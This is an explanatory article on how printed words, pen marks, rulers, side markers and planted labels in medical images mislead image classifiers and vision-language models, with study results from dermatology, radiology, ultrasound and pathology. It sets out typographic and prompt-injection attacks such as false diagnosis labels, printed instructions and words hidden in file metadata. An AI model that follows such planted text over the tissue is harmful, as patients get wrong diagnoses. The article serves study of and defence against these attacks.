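# Text overlays and annotations that mislead clinical multimodal models

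## How text and marks get into medical images, and how models read them

Medical images rarely show only the patient. A chest X-ray has a letter marking the left or right side, an ultrasound image has measurement crosses, and a pathologist may have circled part of a tissue slide in felt pen. Overlays like these are text, symbols or marks that are visible in an image but are not part of the patient's anatomy or tissue. Doctors use them for their purpose and otherwise ignore them, but AI models do not reliably do either.

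The problem is most severe for vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together and answer in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are VLMs, as are many systems researchers now build for radiology and pathology. Because a VLM can read, a word in the image can change its diagnosis even though the tissue is the same, whether the word is there by accident or an attacker planted it. Many older medical AI systems are image classifiers, which assign an image to one of a fixed set of classes and take no text input. Overlays mislead these too, but in a different way.

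### Where overlays come from

Staff and machines add marks at every stage between the examination and the file that a model receives.

- On X-rays, the radiographer lays a lead "L" or "R" beside the body or adds the letter digitally afterwards. Initials, the time, or a word such as "supine" may stand next to it. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, mention "R" markers as a frequent sight in the X-rays from which models learn.
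- On ultrasound, the sonographer freezes the picture, sets calipers (small crosses at the two ends of a structure) and types a caption, often the name of the organ. The machine adds a depth scale, its settings and the maker's logo.
- On CT and MRI, viewing software writes the patient's name, the slice position and the contrast settings in the corners. Radiologists add arrows, circles and measurements for the colleague who ordered the scan.
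- On glass slides, pathologists dot or circle the suspicious area in pen, and the laboratory sticks a label on one end with the case number and the stain. Some people write more on it than that. A slide scanner can capture all of it.
- In skin photographs there may be a paper ruler, a sticker, or the surgeon's ink around a lesion that is about to come out.
- Endoscopes and surgical cameras print the date, the patient's number and device settings beside the moving picture.
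- Screenshots and exports pick up whatever was on the screen, including menus and somebody else's measurements. Textbooks and image libraries add panel letters, arrows and watermarks.

Text and marks on a medical image can be part of its pixels or stored in a separate display layer. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, holds pixels together with data fields about the patient and the scan. Burned-in text is part of the pixels, so users can't hide it, and removing it means painting over that area of the image. When an arrow or caption is in a display layer, the viewer draws it on top of the image, and users can hide it. If a radiologist exports a CT slice as an ordinary picture file with the annotations showing, they become burned in.

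File metadata are data fields stored with the image, and they appear in the picture only if software prints them there. They hold the patient's name, the body part and sometimes a free-text reason for the scan, and one field declares whether the pixels contain burned-in text. A model that receives only pixels cannot read metadata, but a given product may not work that way. In *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026) hid one false word in the metadata of skin images and uploaded them to the web versions of three leading VLMs. Accuracy fell to almost nothing, as it did when the word was in the pixels. They did not examine how the services process an uploaded file, so it remains unknown how the metadata affected the answers. Behrends's *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* reports that the radiologist Brendan Kelly called DICOM headers "a particular vulnerability"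 at a radiology congress in 2026.

### From pixels to tokens

The language model inside a VLM works on tokens, units of text about the size of a short word, and handles each as a vector, a long list of numbers. To answer a question about a picture it needs the picture in the same form. The usual route is this:

1. Software resizes the image to a fixed size or cuts it into tiles. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) gives 448 × 448 pixels as an example of a tile.
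2. A vision encoder divides the image or tile into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. Patches exchange information as they pass through the encoder, so a patch that holds half a letter can pick up the rest of the word.
3. The model merges neighbouring patches to shorten the sequence.
4. A projection converts each result into a vector of the kind that the language model uses for words. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls these vectors pseudo-tokens.
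5. The visual tokens enter the language model's input beside the tokens of the question, and the model writes its answer one token at a time, drawing on both.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, then averages these 4,096 patches down to a 16 × 16 grid of 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels, large enough for a short word in small type.

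Attention, the operation by which tokens in this sequence draw information from one another, mixes printed words, anatomy and the user's question in one space, with nothing to separate them. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes that space as dominated by language, because the language model learned from a huge amount of text. It adds that training rewards the model only for predicting the next word and gives it no incentive to preserve what the visual tokens originally encoded. If a scan has the word "benign" printed on it and the user asks whether the lesion is benign, the model can easily answer by copying the word.

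Researchers have begun to identify the parts of these models that copy text. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) identified attention heads that read text in images and described them as distinct from the heads that retrieve passages from typed text. It called them "OCR heads", after optical character recognition, the conversion of text in an image into machine-readable characters. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) studied two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models and found more overlap between the heads that read images and those that copy text. If that holds widely, models process a phrase on a scan and a phrase in the user's message partly with the same heads.

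*Where Vision Becomes Text* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested which parts of a model's internal activity cause it to read text in images. Steinberg and Gal took photographs containing text, painted the text out, and compared the model's internal activity with and without it. The difference lay mostly along a few directions, which they then removed while the model was running. In Qwen3-VL-4B, this cut reading accuracy by up to 69.6 percentage points, but one version of the deletion raised object-counting accuracy from 91.4% to 98.3%. They suspect that reading competes with other visual tasks for the same capacity. In InternVL3.5-4B, the deletion hurt performance on all the tasks tested, so reading can't always be separated from other visual processing. All five models in the study were small, and none of the images were medical.

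How much the picture counts also depends on how plainly it shows the answer. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, gave eleven open VLMs pictures that contradict expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder where one expects a parrot. They modelled the odds that the image wins as

log-odds = *a* · log(clarity) − *b* · (strength of expectation) + *c*,

and on ten of the eleven models both weights differed clearly from zero. Blurring the image pushed answers towards the expectation. Clarity had the same effect in three commercial models of 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The two factors explain only 3 to 10% of the variation between cases, and the rival to the image here was the model's expectation, with no printed text involved. Still, it is a plausible guess that the same weighing works against a faint tumour beside a crisp printed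 word.

An image classifier cannot read text. It learns a mapping from pixels to classes, so a mark can influence its output only if the mark was associated with a disease in its training images, as when most photographs of melanoma contain surgical ink. A feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being a sign of the disease is called a shortcut. A classifier cannot use the word "benign" if the word never appeared in its training images, whereas a VLM can use it without having seen it on a medical image, because it learned the word's meaning in its language training.

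### CLIP and the discovery of typographic attacks

Researchers first found the weakness in a contrastive encoder, a model that maps images and texts to vectors so that matching pairs lie close together. Such a model can classify an image by comparing its vector with those of several candidate labels and selecting the label with the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. OpenAI announced the best-known contrastive encoder, CLIP, in early 2021. Many VLMs have since used CLIP or a similar model as their vision encoder.

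Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, according to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021). The team found single units that responded both to a thing and to its written name. One fired for spiders, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another, according to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, fired for piggy banks and for a string of dollar signs. When the team added dollar signs to a photograph of a dog, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. It also classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod, an example retold at the time in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. Misleading a model by adding readable words to an image, which can be done with pen and paper, is what OpenAI named a typographic attack.

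Even a made-up word can mislead a model. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which CLIP treated the made-up word "zarp" as a colour because it appeared in the image. VLMs that reason in words make a similar mistake. In *What Color Is the Text?* (2025), a model asked for the colour of a word's lettering first examined the ink, then shifted to the colour the word named.

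Medical encoders have inherited general CLIP models' sensitivity to text in images. Hufe and colleagues traced this sensitivity in the general models to between 4.5% and 10.1% of attention heads, located in the later layers. When they wrote false labels onto skin images, the accuracy of WhyLesionCLIP, a CLIP model for skin lesions, fell from 84.1% to 62.1% on one melanoma dataset.

A drop in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the text misled the model or merely covered part of the image. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, separated the two possibilities on photographs of skin lesions. They measured how far an overlay moved the image's vector towards the meaning of the added text, and subtracted the average movement towards unrelated phrases of similar length. For a false diagnosis, the difference was 0.37 in BiomedCLIP, 0.33 in PubMedCLIP and 0.27 in the ordinary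 CLIP. For an overlay of the same size, position and contrast without diagnostic content, it was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, so the effect came from the text's meaning. The effect rose steeply once the letters were 6 to 10 pixels high at the encoder's input and vanished below that. An encoder that shrinks a large photograph to 224 × 224 pixels may lose a caption that a doctor can read easily, and the model can then appear robust in a test only because the text was too small for it to read.

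The broadest evidence for everyday objects comes from *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026), a dataset first released in 2025. It contains 1,162 real photographs of objects, each with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note beside it, such as a clock with the word "taxi". A second version blanks out the words, and a third puts them back digitally. Models had to choose between the object and the written word. Across 99 contrastive encoders, the handwritten notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and the digital ones by 36.

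With the notes in view, accuracy varied with the encoder's training data but not noticeably with its size. One design ranged from 68% to 92% correct depending on which of ten datasets it was trained on. OpenAI's original CLIP models were the worst at every size. The one used in the LLaVA family of VLMs scored 33.9%, so it followed the note about two times in three.

In full VLMs, a larger language model helped. With the same vision encoder, LLaVA got 58.0% right with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 84.9% with 34 billion. GPT-4o lost less than three points. However, a Llama model with 90 billion parameters did worse than the 34-billion LLaVA. When Westerhoff and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had looked safer on its own, robustness did not clearly improve and general performance fell. GPT-4o's good result also can't be assumed to carry over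 to medicine, where images are harder to recognise than a clock. The newer and stronger models that Güler and colleagues tested could barely tell melanomas from moles in images without an overlay, and adding one printed word was enough to override their answers.

### Instructions, statements and wordless marks

Overlays differ in what they convey, and any of them can arise by accident or by design.

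| Content | Left by accident | Placed on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A request to a colleague on a slide label | A line telling the model to report a healthy organ |
| Statement of a diagnosis | A pathologist's note naming the tumour | "Benign" in the corner of a melanoma image |
| Wordless mark | A pen circle, calipers, a ruler | An arrow pointing at healthy tissue |

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that changes its answer against the user's intent. The text can be an instruction, as in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025), or a single word that gives no instruction, as in the skin study by Güler and colleagues. When nobody meant the text as an attack, the effect is called incidental prompt injection. Text that states the correct diagnosis does not harm the patient at hand, but it spoils a test of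 the model, because a model that merely copies the text appears to diagnose well.

The difference between an instruction and a statement matters most for defence. The radiologist Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli, whom Behrends quotes, traces the problem to the way "instructions and data blur together" in these models. Developers respond by training a model to obey only its user, or by filtering out text that looks like a command. A false label contains no command to refuse, and it looks like text the model should use, such as a side marker or the scale on a ruler. To reject the label, the model has to check it against the tissue, which takes the diagnostic skill that the label is displacing.

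*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLMs outside medicine. Each model received a picture, a question and a false description that contained no instructions, along with a warning that the description might contain errors. On general questions about photographs, Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 85.5% correct to 50.8%, LLaVA-NeXT-7B from 79.5% to 28.7%, and GPT-4o from 78.4% to 70.8%, while Claude Sonnet held steady. Telling the Qwen model to focus on the image, instead of on the text, lowered its preference for the text only from 16.8% to 14.2%. The descriptions were supplied as text alongside the image and the models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current products. They do show that a warning offers only weak protection against a false description.

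Wordless marks need another approach, since neither a command filter nor OCR will find a pen circle. Adversarial noise is a different kind of attack that makes tiny, computed changes to pixel values, which no viewer can see but which change the model's output. It falls outside the subject of overlays because it involves no readable text or visible mark. Faint lettering does count as an overlay, even if a person happens to miss it.

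### How studies measure the damage

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a model classifies as diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it classifies as healthy. Labeling cancers benign lowers sensitivity and leaves patients untreated, while labeling harmless lesions malignant lowers specificity and leads to needless biopsies. Accuracy combines both kinds of error, so a single accuracy figure doesn't show which one occurred.

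Attack success rate, the other common measure, has two meanings. Some studies report how many percentage points the error rate rises between clean and altered images. Others take only the cases the model got right at first and report the share that the overlay turned wrong. In Güler and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified 16 of 26 melanomas (a sensitivity of 61.5%) and 17 of 26 benign moles (a specificity of 65.4%) on clean images, or 33 of 52 images overall. With the opposite diagnosis printed in the corner, it got none right. The error rate rose from 36.5% to 100%, so the attack success rate is 63.5 percentage points by the first definition and 100% (33 of 33) by the second.

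The rise in errors cannot exceed the model's accuracy without the overlay, which makes an inaccurate model look harder to attack than an accurate one. The measure also subtracts wrong answers that become correct by chance when the overlay is added. In the same test, GPT-5.4 lost all 30 of its correct answers but gained one it had missed, so its error rate rose by 29 cases in 52, or 55.8 percentage points.

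## Ink, rulers, calipers and side markers that image classifiers learned to rely on

Researchers knew that marks could mislead medical AI several years before there were VLMs to test. Some image classifiers of that time had learned to use marks in skin photographs and chest X-rays as shortcuts. Researchers found a similar problem in ultrasound.

### Ink and scale bars around moles

Surgeons mark suspicious moles with gentian violet, a blue-violet ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how the ink affects a melanoma classifier approved for the European market. The classifier was trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are close-ups taken through a lit magnifier. Winkler and colleagues photographed 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) with and without ink, then cropped the pictures to the lesion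 to remove the ink.

The AUC in the results below is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen mole. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Image | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped to the lesion | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

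Of the 107 moles, the classifier raised a false alarm on 17 without ink, 58 with ink and 3 after cropping. Heat maps of the most influential pixels highlighted the blue marks. Cropping produced fewer false alarms than leaving the skin unmarked, so it must have helped in some way besides removing the ink, perhaps by making the lesion larger in the frame. The fair measure of the ink's effect is therefore the comparison between the unmarked and inked moles.

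Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was more common on the melanomas in the training images. That would follow from ordinary practice, since doctors mark what worries them. Suppose they ink a share *p* of melanomas and a share *q* of moles. By Bayes' rule,

odds of melanoma with ink = odds from the skin alone × *p* / *q*,

provided that, among lesions with the same diagnosis, ink is unrelated to how the skin looks. If 60% of melanomas and 10% of moles had ink (invented figures), the factor would be 6, and a lesion with a 10% chance of being melanoma would rise to 40%. For the training images that is a correct inference. The ink carries the judgement of a doctor who examined the patient and may have known things that the photograph doesn't show. Training rewards correct predictions regardless of what they rest on, so the classifier learns to use the ink.

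When the experimenters inked every lesion, *p* and *q* both became 1, so the ink carried no information, but the classifier's melanoma scores still rose. An equal rise for all lesions would not change their ranking but would push many moles over the threshold for a melanoma diagnosis. This fits the results, in which specificity nearly halved but the AUC fell by only 0.047.

Rulers had an even larger effect. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier trained on more than 150,000 images. They digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers to pictures of 130 lesions, again 107 moles and 23 melanomas, so nothing else in the picture changed. Without a bar, sensitivity was 87.0% and specificity 87.9%. With the bars, sensitivity stayed between 87% and 95.7%,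 but four of the six cut specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the classifier called every mole a melanoma. Two of the bars also significantly lowered the AUC, to 0.520 and 0.848, so they worsened the ranking of lesions as well as raising the scores.

Although all six scale bars serve the same purpose, two of them did not significantly reduce specificity. The classifier evidently reacted to particular designs, so testing one ruler is little help in predicting the effect of another. Both studies advise keeping the marks out of images meant for a classifier, though the 2021 study allows scale bars if developers take specific countermeasures. Each study included only 23 melanomas, too few to detect a small change in sensitivity.

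### Side markers that identify the hospital

The letter that marks left or right on a chest X-ray can predict disease even though it records no judgement about the patient, because hospitals use different markers and treat different patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained classifiers on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and kept images from a hospital network in Indiana for testing. The three sources supplied 158,323 images. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to go to the radiology department, and the hospital's labels also counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

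A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai test images. A classifier trained on both sources reached 0.931 on the same pool, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The pooled AUC can exceed both because most pairs of a sick and a healthy patient in the pool combine a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH, and recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly.

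Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify the hospital. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. They divided NIH images into a grid of 49 regions and calculated how strongly each one indicated the NIH. The metal side markers were strong indicators. However, an average of 36 regions were each sufficient on their own for 95% certainty, so covering the marker would not have hidden the hospital. Because this analysis used the hospital-identifying network, it shows that a marker reveals where an X-ray was taken, but not that the pneumonia classifier used the marker.

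Many of the COVID-19 detectors published in 2020 were trained on COVID-19 images from one collection and COVID-free images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt such a detector from 408 COVID-19 images, gathered from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 NIH images without the disease. Any difference in style between the two collections therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly, including the shape of the side markers and the arrows that appeared only in the COVID-19 images. They trained a second detector on images from the Valencia region of Spain, where the positive and negative collections at least came from the same area and the same research team.

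Saliency maps, which score each pixel by its influence on the output, often highlighted the lungs but also side markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers also trained a generative network to make COVID-free X-rays resemble those in the COVID-19 collection, and the reverse. The network altered the density of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed markers and annotations. The COVID-19 detectors reliably assigned the altered images to the class they had been made to resemble.

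The last and most direct test changed only the side markers. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01 for the COVID-free image, or from about one chance in a million to even odds. For the COVID-19 image they fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still corresponds to a probability near 99%. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size showed that shifts this large were very unlikely to come from the editing itself. This single pair of images shows that a marker can change a prediction substantially, but not how often that happens. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the predicted odds.

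All these classifiers scored lower at outside hospitals, though by very different amounts:

| Classifier and training images | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC on images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Pneumonia, Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Pneumonia, NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |
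| COVID-19, web and journal images plus NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 (Valencia region) |
| COVID-19, Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 (web, journal and NIH images) |

The performance of the two pneumonia classifiers trained on images from a single source did not fall significantly in Indiana, but the Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The first COVID-19 detector lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost more. DeGrave and colleagues checked some other possible causes of this drop. Simpler networks did no better on outside images, and the gap did not close when Spanish patients were counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image.

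### Calipers and captions in fetal ultrasound

Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) showed in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* that segmentation models are vulnerable to shortcut learning too, even though they have to draw the outline of an organ and a mark in the image can't supply that outline. They trained a segmentation network on routine third-trimester ultrasound screening images with captions and calipers. The images came from a set of 3,775 that showed the fetal head, abdomen and thigh bone and the mother's cervix.

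Lin and colleagues tested the model on the original images and on copies in which software had painted over the text and calipers. They compared the model's outlines with the doctor's using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. Without the marks, the average Dice coefficient fell from 77.0% to 70.9% for the head, from 82.1% to 78.9% for the abdomen, from 93.8% to 91.8% for the thigh bone and from 76.3% to 71.8% for the cervix. These falls are much smaller than those in the skin studies, and painting over the marks may have caused some of the loss, because it can damage the tissue pattern underneath.

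A second experiment avoided that objection. Lin and colleagues used 110 screen recordings of real examinations, in which the sonographer freezes the picture and then adds captions and calipers. The anatomy stays the same throughout, but the network's outline of it shifted as the marks appeared. The Dice coefficient between the first and last outlines averaged 89.1% for the head and 82.4% for the cervix, where a network that ignored the marks would score 100%. A version trained on images without the marks reached 98.4% and 97.0%.

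The network had learned to associate organs with a caption and calipers. When these were missing, it tended to leave out part of the organ or miss it entirely. This is a serious weakness in software meant to outline organs during the scan, before the sonographer has placed any calipers.

### Why a test at the same hospital misses the fault

Developers usually set aside some of their images at random and test the finished model on them. In the skin example, the shares *p* and *q* are then the same in the test images as in the training images, so the ink predicts melanoma equally well in both, and relying on it raises the test score. Testing on held-back images guards against overfitting, in which a model memorises chance details of its training images, but not against a shortcut that holds throughout the hospital's archive.

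Zech and colleagues demonstrated this with sets of 10,000 NIH and 10,000 Mount Sinai patients. They kept the total number of pneumonia cases the same and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the classifier's AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC was at its highest on new patients from the two hospitals (0.899) and at its lowest in Indiana (0.641).

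The problem remains even when a model is built and used at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network identified whether portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Zech and colleagues noticed only when they looked through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different makers. The emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed and had distinctive text labeling the side and the portable scanner.

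The timing of the mark also matters. Archives contain images taken after a doctor has suspected a condition or begun treating it, but hospitals often want the model's prediction before then. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), which doctors treat by inserting a chest drain. A classifier that has learned to rely on the drain does well on archived images but may miss the condition in an untreated patient who has just arrived in the emergency department. The drain is a device, not an overlay, but like ink or calipers, it adds evidence of a doctor's decision to the training images.

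A test at another hospital is better, but it can miss a shortcut that works in both places. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at both the original hospitals and new ones. If either is linked to the disease in both places, a model can use it and still pass the test. The same would hold for ink if dermatologists everywhere mark the lesions they suspect, although the skin studies included no outside test of that kind.

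### Whether foundation models keep the habit

Recent work has turned to medical foundation models, which developers train once on a large collection of images and then adapt to many tasks. Much of the evidence concerns chest drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an older classifier for collapsed lungs whose AUC was 0.940 on X-rays with a drain and 0.770 on those without. They also cite Sourget and colleagues, who found that six medical contrastive encoders, used without further training for the task, all did better on X-rays with drains. Patients with a drain may also have had a more obvious collapse, so the drain may not explain the whole difference.

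Pedersen and colleagues examined one of the six, MedCLIP, by attaching small classifiers called linear probes to 17 points in its image encoder. They trained the probes to detect collapsed lungs and left the encoder unchanged. The final probe had an AUC of 0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in the older classifier. That gap is hard to trust because a network had assigned the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and three of the five images that the researchers inspected showed a drain despite being labeled as having none. The probes were also trained on the same NIH collection in which drains and collapsed lungs go together, so they could have learned to use drains as a shortcut even if the encoder only registers that a drain is present.

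Side markers appeared in a second test, on X-rays from a Spanish hospital with two makes of scanner. The probes' confidence rose early in the encoder, as it typically had in earlier experiments when the shortcut was spread across the whole image, like scanner noise. But the images from one scanner also had an "R" in the corner, so Pedersen and colleagues could not tell whether the model was responding to the noise or the letter. That scanner's test images included only four collapsed lungs.

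A model can hold information about a scanner or a hospital without that information affecting its diagnosis, according to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026). The review describes an experiment by Zhang on UNI, a foundation model for pathology. Filtering hospital information out of the model's output lowered the AUC for recognising the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for recognising disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the diagnosis had hardly depended on the hospital information.

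*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) reached a similar result in fetal ultrasound, using an ordinary image classifier trained to recognise which part of the body a scan shows. A probe could identify the make of scanner from the classifier's internal vectors with an AUC of 0.914, but the weights the classifier used for body parts were nearly unrelated to those that identified the scanner. When the researchers selected training images so that most pictures of each body part came from one scanner, the two sets of weights began to align. Accuracy stayed about the same, so it did not reveal the change. The researchers did not test calipers or captions.

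Other work suggests that larger models still take shortcuts. *RoentMod* (2025), which used software to add and remove diseases in chest X-rays, found that many public models, including foundation models, treat signs of one disease as evidence for another. Adding these edited images to the training set removed the shortcut. It is less clear how medical models carry out shortcuts internally. In October 2026, *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of annotations on chest X-rays, reported that no earlier work was known to have located the components responsible for shortcuts in a medical vision transformer, the type of encoder that most VLMs use.

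Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) warn in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* that a simple audit can attribute a VLM's answers to the wrong feature. If most of a hospital's pneumonia patients have a certain side marker on their X-rays, a VLM's pneumonia diagnoses will coincide with that marker even if the model uses only the lungs. Their method instead finds the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a visual concept, and calculates how much a small shift in that direction would change the answer.

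Janizek and colleagues tested the method on artificial images of shapes, using models they had trained to rely on a misleading feature. The method identified the direction of that feature's effect in 92% of trials, compared with 18% for an audit based on coincidence alone. It failed for features defined by their position in the image, such as left or right. It also needs access to a model's internal activity, so the researchers could not apply it directly to commercial models like ChatGPT and instead studied open models that behaved similarly.

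## Pen marks and watermarks on pathology slides

The main study of accidental text in medical images is *A pen mark is all you need*, in which Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues tested VLMs on pathology slides with the kind of writing that pathologists leave on them in ordinary work. It appeared as a preprint in December 2024 and in the journal NEJM AI in 2025, under the title *Incidental Prompt Injections on Vision–Language Models in Real-Life Histopathology*. The detailed figures come from the preprint. *Potential weakness of popular AI models*, a summary of the journal version by one of the institutes involved (EKFZ for Digital Health), describes the same pattern, in which answers were nearly perfect when the writing was correct and almost always wrong when it was false.

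### How many slides have writing on them

Pathologists write on slides to document a case, to prepare teaching material, or to show the laboratory which tissue to use for genetic tests. Typical notes give the stage of a tumour or the number of lymph nodes that contain cancer.

The team checked for pen marks on 3,795 slides from nine groups of patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. On average, 11.6% of the slides had them, ranging from 0.9% for ovarian cancer to 32.8% for prostate cancer. Hospitals may have wiped or cropped slides before contributing them, so ordinary archives could contain more.

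Five German pathology institutes then each checked at least 100 randomly chosen cases from the previous five years. In 30.1% of cases at least one slide had a pen mark, and 18.1% of all slides were marked. Of the marked slides, 66.6% had readable text and 44.7% had an outlined area of tissue; some had both. Multiplying the averages suggests that about 12% of all slides had readable text. (The preprint's discussion puts marked slides at "around 25%", which is higher than the average in either survey.)

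Only some of that text could mislead a model. The examples from TCGA include case numbers and institution names, as well as lymph node counts, tumour sizes and words that distinguish cancer from healthy tissue. The surveys did not record how often the text stated a diagnosis, or how often it was wrong.

Correct notes inflate a model's score when researchers test it on such archives. Suppose a model is right on half of all clean slides and copies any diagnosis written on a slide. If 12% of the test slides have the correct diagnosis written on them, the model will score 56%. The error could be larger in a collection marked as heavily as the prostate slides.

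### Stage, lymph nodes and mutations

The first experiment used 42 slides and three questions, which the team chose because a pathologist can answer them fairly easily without high magnification:

- How far has the tumour grown? The 14 slides came from patients with colorectal cancer, and the models chose among five stages, from Tis (confined to the lining) to T4.
- How many of the lymph nodes on the slide contain cancer? The 13 slides came from patients with breast cancer, and there were up to 20 possible answers.
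- Which mutation does the tumour have? The 15 slides showed papillary thyroid cancer, nine with a mutation in the BRAF gene and six with one in a RAS gene. The two mutations rarely occur together and give the tissue a different look. The models could also answer "wild type", meaning neither.

The team made three versions of each slide: one without a label, one with a true label and one with a false label. They wrote the labels with Microsoft Word's handwriting function and placed them on the whitest part of the image, away from the tissue. False labels for stage and lymph nodes were at least two steps from the truth, so a T3 tumour might be labelled T1 but not T2. Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each answered three times per image, for a total of 1,134 answers.

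| Share of correct answers | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour stage, no label | 38% | 50% | 68% |
| Lymph nodes, no label | 31% | 36% | 23% |
| Mutation, no label | 60% | 93% | 38% |
| All three tasks, false label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All three tasks, true label | 100% | 100% | 84% |

The false labels lowered accuracy because of their content. They did not hide any tissue, and true labels of the same kind in the same place raised accuracy, so the mere presence of writing does not explain the drop.

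Some of the scores without a label overstate the models' diagnostic skill. A model that answered "BRAF" every time would get 60% on the mutation task, which is exactly what Claude 3 Opus scored. If a model is guessing, it has no diagnostic skill for a false label to disrupt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can't have been just guessing, because it got 93% of the mutation answers right without a label. It got none right with a false one, so a one-word label overrode whatever it had been using in the tissue.

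GPT-4o scored 84% when the correct answer was written on the slide, so it did not copy every label. Yet it never gave the correct answer when the label was false.

The team also asked the models to raise a flag if anything about a request seemed suspicious or contradictory, so a model could repeat the label and still warn the doctor. On the mutation task, the models raised more flags for slides with false labels than for slides without labels (*p* = 0.015 for the three models together). They showed no clear tendency to flag the conflict on tumour stage and lymph nodes, even though these are the two tasks where a pathologist can check the label by looking at the slide.

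### Logos of invented cancer centres

A handwritten note probably records a pathologist's conclusion, and Clusmann and colleagues accepted that a model might reasonably use it. So they tested logos, which nobody would use to record a diagnosis. They designed logos for two invented institutions, a "National Ovarian Cancer Center" and a "National Prostate Cancer Center", and put them in the top right corner of 15 slides of ovarian cancer and 15 of prostate cancer. The models had to choose which organ the cancer came from: breast, prostate, ovary, colon or rectum, or lung. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

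| Share of correct answers | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian slides, no logo | 2% | 29% | 22% |
| Prostate slides, no logo | 58% | 58% | 13% |
| Both, no logo | 30% | 43% | 18% |
| Both, logo of the wrong centre | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Both, logo of the right centre | 90% | 90% | 100% |

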